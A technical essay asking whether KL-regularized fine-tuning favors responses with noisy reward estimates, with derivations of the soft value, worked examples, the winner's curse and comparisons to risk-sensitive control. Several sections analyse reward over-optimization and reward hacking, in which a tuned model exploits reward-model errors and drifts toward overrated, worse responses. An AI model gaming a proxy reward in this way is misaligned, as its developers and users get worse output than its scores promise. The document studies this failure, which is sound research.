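# Does KL-regularized fine-tuning favor noisy reward estimates?

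## KL-regularized fine-tuning, reward models and the soft value

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a pretrained generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce outputs that score high on a numerical measure of quality, called the reward. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers add it because the reward is usually a learned estimate, and a model that optimizes the estimate too hard ends up exploiting its errors.

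The best value that the penalized objective can reach has the same formula that economists use for the price a risk-loving gambler would put on a lottery. Spread in the estimated rewards raises this value, and estimation errors add spread. This raises the question of whether a penalty meant to restrain optimization also favors responses whose reward is poorly known.

The question matters because KL-regularized fine-tuning is common. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still use a KL penalty. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, partly because automatically checked answers are harder to exploit. For image generators, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes KL-regularized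 reward maximization as the most common formulation. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) proposed the penalty for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, to stop them from getting high aesthetic scores without producing better pictures.

### Reward models and their errors

A reward model stands in for human judgment. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which one they prefer, and fit a model to the answers. In the usual recipe they take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single score, r̂, for the whole response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

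P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(A) − r̂(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

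The result is a proxy reward r̂ = r + ε, where r is the true reward, the quality that the developers want, and ε is the error. Some of the error comes from people judging the same responses inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Training also discards information about how strongly people felt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that the standard procedure turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same hard label.

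More labels would average out much of that, but they would not help where a single score per response cannot represent people's preferences. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, typically because a different attribute decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ in what they prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers cannot recover the mix of preferences in a varied group from pairwise choices alone and would need rankings of at least three responses.

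Reward models also make systematic errors. If the better responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, a reward model may score detail and politeness more highly even where they are irrelevant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where such models struggle to learn whether an answer is correct and instead rely on how detailed the solution looks. Lambert also lists length, formatting and flattery of the user as biases in preference data. Fine-tuning adds to the problem because the model drifts toward responses unlike those that people compared. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes practical RLHF as a compromise in which the model should move far enough to improve but stay where the proxy is still reliable. If the model moves too far, the result is over-optimization, in which the proxy reward still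 rises while the true reward falls.

### The objective and its optimum

Fix a prompt and let y range over the possible responses. The reference policy π_ref is the model before fine-tuning, and π is any candidate for the model afterwards; each assigns a probability to every y. Fine-tuning maximizes

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

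A little algebra solves the problem exactly. Reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β log(π_tilt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this expression for r̂ into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

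objective(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_tilt).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So the unique best policy is the exponential tilt, π_tilt, and the best value is the soft value, β log Z = β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)]. By the same identity, every other policy falls short of the soft value by β times its KL divergence from π_tilt. Zhang (2026) states this form as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

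The only condition is that Z be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and observes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

When β is large, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β, so the soft value approaches E_ref[r̂], the mean reward of the untuned model. The KL penalty then leaves almost nothing to gain by moving away from that model. When β is small, the best response dominates the average of exp(r̂/β) that defines Z. If that response has reward r_max and reference probability p, then Z lies between p exp(r_max/β) and exp(r_max/β). The soft value therefore lies between r_max − β log(1/p) and r_max, and it tends to r_max as β shrinks to zero.

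For example, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that one in ten reference responses is correct.

| β | Share of correct answers under the exponential tilt | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.1046 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.1586 |
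| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.7698 |
| 0.001 | 1.0000 | 0.9977 |

The last row is no exaggeration, since Brantley and colleagues set β to 0.001 when they update the model.

### The soft value as the price of a gamble

In economics, a utility function u converts a payoff into the satisfaction it brings, and a rational agent maximizes average utility. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure payoff that the agent judges exactly as good as the gamble, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). If u is a straight line, the certainty equivalent equals the mean of X and the agent is risk-neutral. It is below the mean if u bends downward (risk-averse) and above the mean if u bends upward (risk-seeking).

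O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, works with the exponential utility u(X) = τ(exp(X/τ) − 1), which bends upward for positive τ. Its certainty equivalent is

τ log E[exp(X/τ)].

Exponential utility, with linear utility as its limiting case, is the only kind under which the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. Consider a gamble whose payoff is the proxy reward of one response drawn from the reference policy. With τ = β, its certainty equivalent is β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)], which is exactly the soft value. This correspondence is well known in risk-sensitive control, where *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses it to translate between attitudes to risk and KL penalties.

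(The literature is a mess of letters and signs. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) β is the inverse of the coefficient here, and positive values are risk-seeking. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) flips the sign, so that positive values are risk-averse.)

How much more than the mean does this agent demand? Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

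soft value = mean + variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) + …,

where all the moments are those of r̂ across responses from the reference policy. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the terms after the variance vanish and the formula is exact. Otherwise it is an approximation for large β, and a poor one for small β. In the mathematics example the mean is 0.1 and the variance 0.09. At β = 10 the first two terms give 0.1045, against a true soft value of 0.1046. At β = 0.001 they give 45.1, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Below a β of about 0.26 the full series does not even converge.

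For any β, setting π = π_ref in the identity for the objective shows that the soft value equals E_ref[r̂] + β KL(π_ref‖π_tilt), as Zhang also derives. The second term is the premium over the mean, and it is zero only if all reference responses have the same reward.

The variance premium in KL-regularized fine-tuning is the gain from selecting better responses minus the KL penalty, and doesn't reflect a preference for risk. The gambler has to accept whatever response is drawn, but fine-tuning can make good responses more frequent, which raises the mean reward more when rewards are more spread out. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the exponential tilt raises the mean reward by 2. The divergence is 2 nats, so the penalty is 1, and the net gain of 1 equals variance/(2β).

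Whether the gain is real depends on where the spread in rewards comes from. If the reward model is perfect and the responses differ in quality, the fine-tuned model writes better responses. If all the responses are equally good and the spread consists entirely of errors, the soft value still exceeds the average reward by 1, but the model has moved 2 nats from its starting point without improving. The variance in the formula does not distinguish quality differences from errors. Nor does it measure how well the developers know the reward of any particular response. Two responses with a score of 3 get the same multiplier, exp(3/β), even if one score rests on thousands of similar comparisons and the other on a wild extrapolation. The formula alone therefore does not establish that fine-tuning favors noisy estimates.

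### Fixed errors, fresh noise and exponentiated noise

The answer depends on how the error behaves when the same response is scored again. O'Donoghue illustrates the underlying distinction with a biased coin. The coin's probability of heads is fixed but unknown, and an observer learns more about it with every flip. The outcome of the next flip, however, stays random no matter how many flips the observer has seen.

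A fixed error resembles the unknown bias. An ordinary reward model is deterministic, so if it overrates a response by 2 points, it does so every time it scores that response during training. More preference data might correct the mistake, but fine-tuning against the existing reward model will not. Fresh noise resembles the flips, because each scoring produces a new error. It arises when a developer asks a human rater for a new score each time, or randomly samples the verdict of a language model judge. The objective contains a plain average of rewards, so noise with mean zero for each response does not change it.

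Fresh noise can become a fixed error. The participants who reversed themselves after three days produced fresh noise, because asking again could bring a different answer. When a developer trains a reward model on one round of their answers, any noise that did not average out becomes a fixed error in the model's parameters. Calling a reward model "noisy" hides this change and probably causes much of the confusion about risk-seeking.

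Exponentiated noise is random error in a single response's score that passes through the exponential before being averaged. Hahami and colleagues show how this can arise when a probability distribution over each response's reward replaces the single score. From one Bayesian argument, they derive an effective reward of β log E[exp(r̂/β)], where the average runs over the uncertainty about that one response. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). This has the same form as the expansion of the soft value, but σ² here measures uncertainty about one response, whereas the earlier variance measured differences between many. This rule does favor responses whose rewards are uncertain, and the effect can be large. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, an uncertain response gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally probable one whose reward is known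 to be μ.

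## How a fixed error in the reward model raises the promised value

Suppose a developer fine-tunes against an ordinary reward model, whose error ε(y) for each response y is fixed. Evaluating the tuned policy's objective with the proxy reward gives the promised value. Evaluating it with the true reward gives the delivered value, which the developer usually can't compute. Both versions subtract the same KL penalty, so

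promised value − delivered value = E_π[r̂] − E_π[r] = E_π[ε].

The overstatement is the average error over the tuned model's responses. A developer who checks the reward model on responses from the reference policy measures a different average. Errors that cancel among reference responses need not cancel after tuning, because the exponential tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) × exp(ε/β), up to a constant. For a given true reward, overrated responses become more common and underrated ones rarer. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this identity to analyze systems that keep learning the reward while they act.

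Not every error makes the promised value too high. If true rewards center on zero and the reward model halves them all, it underestimates the best responses, and the tuned model's true value is higher than promised. Errors unrelated to quality do make the promised value too high, by an amount that can be calculated exactly in the Gaussian case.

### Gaussian errors independent of the true reward

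Assume that across reference responses, the true reward and the error are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ_r² and σ_ε², respectively. Assume also that fine-tuning reaches the exponential tilt, so the promised value equals the soft value.

Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean zero and variance σ² by exp(x/β) gives, after completing the square, a Gaussian with the same variance and mean σ²/β. Its KL divergence from the original is σ²/(2β²). Since exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(ε/β), the tilt shifts the true reward and the error separately, and the two divergences add:

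- mean true reward = σ_r²/β
- mean error = σ_ε²/β
- KL divergence = (σ_r² + σ_ε²)/(2β²)

The promised value is the mean proxy reward minus β times the divergence, which equals (σ_r² + σ_ε²)/(2β). The delivered value uses the mean true reward instead and equals (σ_r² − σ_ε²)/(2β). The promised value is therefore too high by σ_ε²/β.

We can extend the earlier Gaussian example, with σ_r = 1 and β = 0.5, by giving the reward model errors with σ_ε = 0.5.

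| | Perfect reward model | Reward model with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean true reward | 2 | 2 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Promised value | 1 | 1.25 |
| Delivered value | 1 | 0.75 |

Compared with tuning on the true reward, half of the 0.5 overstatement is a promised value that is too high, and the other half is a real loss. The loss comes entirely from a larger KL penalty, since the responses are just as good on average.

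Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when true rewards are Gaussian, no policy within a KL budget of K nats can raise the average true reward by more than σ_r√(2K). With 2.5 nats, this limit is about 2.24. The tuned model gains only 2, which tuning against a perfect reward model would have achieved with 2 nats. So a fifth of the divergence went into selecting for errors, the same as the errors' share of the proxy's variance (0.25 out of 1.25).

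In this case, the mean true reward, σ_r²/β, keeps rising as β falls, whatever the size of the errors, so there is no over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached the same conclusion by calculating the expected true reward at a given proxy score. When errors are independent and Gaussian, selecting for a higher proxy score raises true quality and error in proportion to their variances, so true reward always rises with the proxy. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, and they concluded that real errors must either violate these assumptions or lower true reward in some other way.

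If the error is independent of the true reward, the factor exp(ε/β) has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The tuned model then has exactly the same distribution of true rewards as if the reward model had been perfect. This holds for any error distribution, Gaussian or not, as long as the soft value is finite, but heavy-tailed errors can make it infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with independent, light-tailed errors and no upper bound on true reward, the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. They add that independence seems not to hold in practice.

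One reason is that developers have a limited number of comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' model, having only M comparisons puts a second upper limit on the gain, σ_r√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The remaining responses have not been compared, so the data don't show which of them are good. If a reward model gives them all an average score, it underrates the excellent ones and overrates the terrible ones, so its errors depend on the true reward.

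The formulas also imply that the delivered value is negative if σ_ε exceeds σ_r. Measured by true reward minus the KL penalty, the developer would then have done better to leave the model alone, even though its responses improved. If the penalty reflects real harm from divergence, such as lost skills or less varied answers, that harm outweighs the improvement. But if the penalty is only a precaution against reward errors, the average true reward is the better measure, and it rose.

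### Errors that are larger for some responses

In the Gaussian example, every response's error comes from the same distribution, so the example can't show whether fine-tuning favors responses with noisier scores. That would require some scores to be noisier than others.

Suppose that all responses have a true reward of zero. The reward model scores half of the reference probability mass exactly. The other half consists of a great many responses, each with its own independent error of +1 or −1, equally likely. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the weight of an overrated response by exp(2), about 7.39, and that of an underrated one by exp(−2), about 0.14. The average multiplier in the noisy half is 3.76, while exactly scored responses keep a multiplier of 1. After dividing by Z = (1 + 3.76)/2 = 2.38, the shares are:

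| Responses | Reference policy | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored exactly | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Overrated by 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Underrated by 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The noisy half's share rises from 0.50 to 0.79. The promised value is 0.5 × log 2.38 = 0.43. Subtracting the average error under the tuned model, 0.76, gives a delivered value of −0.33, all of it KL penalty. The best policy here is the reference policy, which has a value of zero.

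Fixed errors can make fine-tuning favor noisy estimates. No single response gains from being uncertain, since the tilt depends only on its score. The group gains because responses with overestimated scores grow more than those with underestimated scores shrink. A response can lose at most its whole share, while a multiplier of 7 can increase a share by much more than that. Fine-tuning therefore treats the group like a single response with a score of β log E[exp(ε/β)] = 0.66. Hahami and colleagues derived this formula as the effective reward under exponentiated noise, where it describes uncertainty in one response's score, but it also applies here to a group of responses with fixed scores.

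This effect produces over-optimization if the noisy responses are also worse. If their true reward drops to −0.5 and the errors stay at ±1, their proxy scores are 0.5 and −1.5. The exactly scored responses still have true and proxy rewards of zero.

| β | Share of noisy responses | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.468 | −0.018 | −0.234 |
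| 1 | 0.483 | 0.126 | −0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.269 | −0.290 |
| 0.25 | 0.787 | 0.393 | −0.394 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table as β decreases. The true reward rises slightly to a peak at a β of about 1.8, then falls below its starting point once β is less than about 0.82. As β approaches zero, the model writes only overrated bad responses, and the true reward approaches −0.5.

A lemma in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why the true reward rises and then falls. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity under the tilted policy changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the optimized reward under that policy. In the reference policy, the errors in the noisy half cancel, so its average proxy score is −0.5, below the exactly scored half's average of 0. The true and proxy rewards therefore have a positive covariance, and a little tuning raises the true reward.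 But tuning also makes the underrated responses in the noisy half less likely, which raises that half's average proxy score. When this average passes zero, the worse half has the higher average proxy score, the covariance becomes negative, and further tuning lowers the true reward. This happens at β ≈ 1.8, where the true reward peaks.

Under the reference policy, the errors in this example are uncorrelated with the true reward but not independent of it, because their spread is larger where the true reward is lower. A validation test that checks only whether the errors correlate with the true reward would miss this dependence.

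Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found a similar effect in best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They show that independent Gaussian errors never make the true reward fall as N grows. But if the spread of the Gaussian errors depends on the true reward, the outcome for large N converges to the true reward at which the spread is largest, even if that is the worst reward available, because the chance of an extreme score depends far more on the width of a Gaussian than on a small shift of its center. In their simulations, four of the six settings where scores were noisiest at low true reward had a clear downturn by N = 512, and the largest fall ended below random selection. Rank accuracy was still 0.83 in one of the failing settings, so a respectable average accuracy does not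 rule out this failure.

A similar rule holds for the exponential tilt. If a group's errors are Gaussian with variance σ², they help the group as much as an extra σ²/(2β) of reward would. If the group's true reward is d below that of exactly scored responses, this bonus exceeds the deficit when β is below σ²/(2d). For σ = 1 and d = 0.5, the threshold is β = 1.

True reward can peak more than once as selection gets stronger, if quality goes up and down several times as the proxy score increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true reward, which is too general. According to the theorem, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, for the exponential tilt as well as for best-of-N. The paper calls the peak, where there is one, the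 hacking threshold. Gui and colleagues state more carefully, for best-of-N, that true reward has no more turns than the curve of average quality against proxy rank. In the example with bad noisy responses, quality is −0.5 at the lowest score, 0 at the middle one and −0.5 at the highest, so the curve has one peak, and the tuned model's true reward also has one.

### Rare responses and shared errors

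It matters that the noisy half consisted of many responses. Replace them with a single noisy response whose reference probability is p. All true rewards are zero again, the other scores are exact, and β = 0.5. Depending on how the reward model's training happened to go, the error of this response is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After tuning, the response has probability

p exp(±2) / (1 − p + p exp(±2)).

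| Reference probability | Tuned, error +1 | Tuned, error −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.015 | 0.233 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.549 | 0.767 |

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a rare response with a noisy reward estimate on average, by a factor of 3.5 if its reference probability is 1%. The average probability stays the same if the reference probability is 50%, and falls if it is higher.

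The pattern follows from the curvature of the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which converts log-odds into a probability. An error of ε in the reward estimate moves the log-odds of the response by ε/β. For probabilities below one half, the logistic function curves upward, so an upward step adds more probability than an equal downward step removes. Above one half it curves downward, and the asymmetry reverses. For example, a response with 90% of the probability can gain at most 10 percentage points but can lose up to 90. Fine-tuning therefore favors noisy estimates only for responses with a probability below one half.

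Nearly every complete response from a language model is rare, because a few hundred words can combine in so many ways. This would bring the preference for noise close to its maximum if the reward model's errors were independent, but similar responses tend to share errors. A reward model that overrates long answers overrates millions of them together, and in this calculation they behave like one response with their combined probability. If all the responses in the noisy half had the same error, that half would end up with a share of 0.88 or 0.12, depending on the error's sign, and 0.50 on average. The earlier figure of 0.79 required independent errors. How strongly real fine-tuning favors noisy estimates therefore depends on how many separate mistakes a reward model makes and how much probability each one covers, which is harder to measure than the model's overall accuracy.

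Shared errors raise the promised value on average, even when they don't make noisy responses more common. In one such case, the whole noisy half shares a single error. The promised value is 0.72 if the error is positive and −0.28 if it is negative, for an average of 0.22. The delivered value is −0.16 in both cases, so the objective overstates the result by 0.38 on average.

### The winner's curse

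This overstatement is an instance of the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that management researchers also call it postdecision surprise or the optimizer's curse, and describes it as a form of regression to the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased.

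The argument carries over to KL-regularized fine-tuning in a few lines. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. Scored with the proxy, its objective is its true value plus its average error, E_π*[ε]. The tuned policy has the highest proxy objective of all policies, so the promised value is at least that large. Now suppose that the reward model is unbiased: if the developer repeated the whole training process with fresh data many times, the error of each response would average zero. Since π* doesn't depend on the errors, its average error is zero as well. Hence, averaged over these repetitions,

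promised value ≥ best attainable value ≥ delivered value.

In the Gaussian example these are 1.25, 1 and 0.75. The argument needs neither Gaussian errors nor independence between responses.

When a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate from three equally good options with independent Gaussian errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because errors then decide fewer of the choices. For three options, it is 0.54 standard deviations if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* their original paper, which had given 0.22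 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.

With Gaussian errors, the same rule gives the overstatement for picking the top option and for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, although fine-tuning is gentler. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that measures several proposed changes to itself and adopts the one with the largest measured gain. The measured gain exceeds the true gain by (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the winner is expected to beat the average. The term h² is the fraction of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences, so 1 − h² is the share due to error. The product σκ is the apparent improvement from selection, which for the exponential tilt is the rise in proxy reward, (σ_r² + σ_ε²)/β. Multiplying this by the error share gives σ_ε²/β,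 the overstatement derived earlier. In the example, the overstatement is a fifth of 2.5, or 0.5.

The curse also favors options with unreliable estimates. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. For half of them, the errors in the estimates were four times as large as for the others. Picking the highest estimate led to one of these speculative charities 93% of the time. Ignoring them altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Again each option was one of many, with its own error, and those are the conditions under which the exponential tilt favors noisy responses. (With a known error spread, shrinking the unreliable estimates toward the average removes the bias.)

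### Systematic errors on rare responses

The winner's curse for unbiased estimates assumes that errors would average out over repeated training, but many reward model errors would not. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, yet the predicted improvement from optimizing against it is spurious and arbitrarily large. The model has unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not help. It is wrong in some region of the input space because it belongs to a family that can't represent the truth exactly, and optimization finds that region.

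Such errors can matter even when they are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward is a weighted average of true acceptability (60%) and a spurious feature (40%). Of the two common responses, the better one has the higher reward, so the reward looks informative. The rare response is the worst of the three but has the highest reward because of the spurious feature, so strong enough tuning selects it.

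Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a model of this kind in which the damage is easy to calculate. Good outputs have a true and a proxy reward of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the proxy mistakenly gives them a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the reference policy produces bad outputs 1% of the time. The mean squared error of the proxy on reference outputs is then only 0.04. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(1/β), so bad outputs make up 7% of the total at β = 0.5, 60% at 0.2, and more than 99% at 0.1. At β = 0.2 the promised value is 0.18 and the delivered value is −1.02. In the example with noisy scores, true reward improved at first. Here it falls from the start, because the proxy already ranks bad outputs above good ones among the reference policy's outputs.

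The loss can therefore be large even when the average error on reference outputs is small. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, compared with tuning on the true reward, tuning on the proxy reduces the delivered value by at most 1/(2β) times the variance of the error times a coverage factor. If developers measure the variance on reference outputs, the coverage factor is the largest ratio by which tuning on the proxy, the true reward or a mixture of the two increases the probability of any output. In the Gaussian example, the loss is exactly 1/(2β) times the error variance, because the tilt shifts the errors without changing their spread. With rare bad outputs at β = 0.2, the error variance is again about 0.04, but tuning makes each bad output 60 times as likely. The bound is then 5.9, and the actual loss is 1.02.

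## When KL regularization is neutral to random rewards and when it seeks them

A language model that grades the same essay twice may give it a 6 the first time and an 8 the second. Such fresh noise is a form of outside randomness, meaning that the policy can't control how it turns out, even though it can choose actions with uncertain consequences. Random transitions are another form. These are chance events that follow an action, such as a gust of wind that pushes a drone off course.

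KL-regularized training favors actions with random rewards if it takes the exponential of the reward before averaging over the outside randomness. High draws then raise the average more than low draws lower it, so spread increases an action's value. If the method averages first, only each action's mean reward matters.

### Risk-sensitive control

Control theorists have studied objectives that take the exponential first for half a century. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* credits Howard and Matheson (1972) with the first investigation, for Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and then moves to a random new state. The policy maximizes

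β log E[exp(R/β)],

where R is the total reward and the average covers both the policy's choices and the environment's responses. As in the expansion of the soft value, a positive β rewards variance, and a negative β penalizes it. Here β only sets the attitude to risk, since the objective has no reference policy.

Jacobson applied the idea to linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian disturbances. In the ordinary version of that problem, the best controller doesn't depend on the size of the disturbances. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* that it does under Jacobson's objective.

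*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) gives an example with three actions. A long shot gives a reward of 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, a coin toss gives 4 or 0, and a safe action always gives 1. The mean rewards are 1, 2 and 1, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the coin toss. Under the exponential objective with β = 2, the actions are worth 5.5, 2.9 and 1, so the agent chooses the long shot. With β = −1, they are worth 0.1, 0.7 and 1, so it chooses the safe action.

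### Separate penalties for the policy and the transitions

KL-regularized fine-tuning also produces an exponential, so it is tempting to treat it as risk-seeking control. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* shows where the two differ. Its formulation optimizes over a policy and also over a fictitious set of transition probabilities, with a separate KL penalty for each. With rewards in place of the paper's costs, the objective is

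E[R] − β KL(policy‖reference policy) − β_T KL(fictitious transitions‖true transitions),

where both divergences add up over all the steps. The policy always maximizes this expression. If β_T is positive, the fictitious transitions maximize it too, so the plan assumes good luck and pays a penalty for assuming it. If β_T is negative, the fictitious transitions minimize the expression, and the plan assumes bad luck. A designer can also fix the transitions at their true probabilities, which removes the last term.

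The solution works backward from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of being in state s. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β_T log E_true[exp(V(s′)/β_T)]

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(Q(s, a)/β)],

where s′ is the random next state. With fixed transitions, the first line becomes r(s, a) + E_true[V(s′)], an ordinary average. The second line is the familiar soft value, and it stays the same in every case. So the penalty on the policy produces an exponential over actions, which the policy does control. Only a penalty on the transitions produces an exponential over outside randomness.

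The difference is large in the three-action example. Suppose the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time and β = 2.

| Action | Mean reward | Share with fixed transitions | Share with β_T = 2 | Share with β_T = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Sure payment | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With fixed transitions, the long shot and the sure payment get equal shares because they have the same mean. A KL penalty on the policy alone is neutral to outside randomness, however small β is.

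Some developers tune in rounds and make the latest model the new reference policy each time. This doesn't introduce risk-seeking either. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* proves that with fixed transitions, no such round can lower the plain expected reward. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* similarly explains that the KL term in trust-region methods keeps each update small for stability and is unrelated to risk.

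Setting β_T equal to β gives linearly solvable control, which Kappen and Todorov developed in the mid-2000s. Substituting z = exp(V/β) turns the two equations into one:

z(s) = E_ref[exp(r(s, a)/β) E_true[z(s′)]].

This equation is linear in z, which makes it much easier to solve. It also means that z(s) is the average of exp(R/β) over runs of the reference policy starting in s, so we can estimate it by simulating those runs, without planning backward.

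The drawback is that the solution treats luck and choice alike. This is accurate if the agent can change the transition probabilities and incurs a penalty for doing so. That is true of fine-tuning a diffusion model, because the random steps belong to the model and training changes them. It is not true of a drone in the wind, because the drone can't control the wind. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, raise this objection to a risk-sensitive version of linearly solvable control, which assumes that the agent can set the transition distribution as it likes.

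For text generation, the choice of β_T makes no difference. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. Since the transitions are deterministic, any fictitious transition that departs from the true one incurs an infinite penalty. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the random variable that matters in RLHF is the reward. (Language models that browse the web, run code or talk to users over several turns do face random transitions.)

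The tuned model still samples its responses at random, but this randomness doesn't make attitudes to risk matter again. Ito and Kashima study objectives in which the exponential contains both the reward and the penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy. They prove that with deterministic transitions, the risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse versions have the same optimal policy. The earlier formula for the exponential tilt suggests that this is because a response with a higher reward has a correspondingly higher penalty, so the net payoff is β log Z for every response and carries no risk.

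### Control as inference

The same exponentials also arise when researchers treat control as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that none is positive. The policy is then the probability of each action, given that every step was optimal.

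But success is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. In the three-action example with β = 2, the probability that the long shot yielded a reward of 10 rises from 10% to 94% once we condition on the outcome being "optimal". Levine derives the optimistic formula for Q with β_T = β, and warns that the resulting agent may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. In effect, the inference lets the agent alter the transitions, subject to a penalty. Levine fixes this by holding the transitions at their true probabilities and inferring only the actions, which restores the ordinary average over next states.

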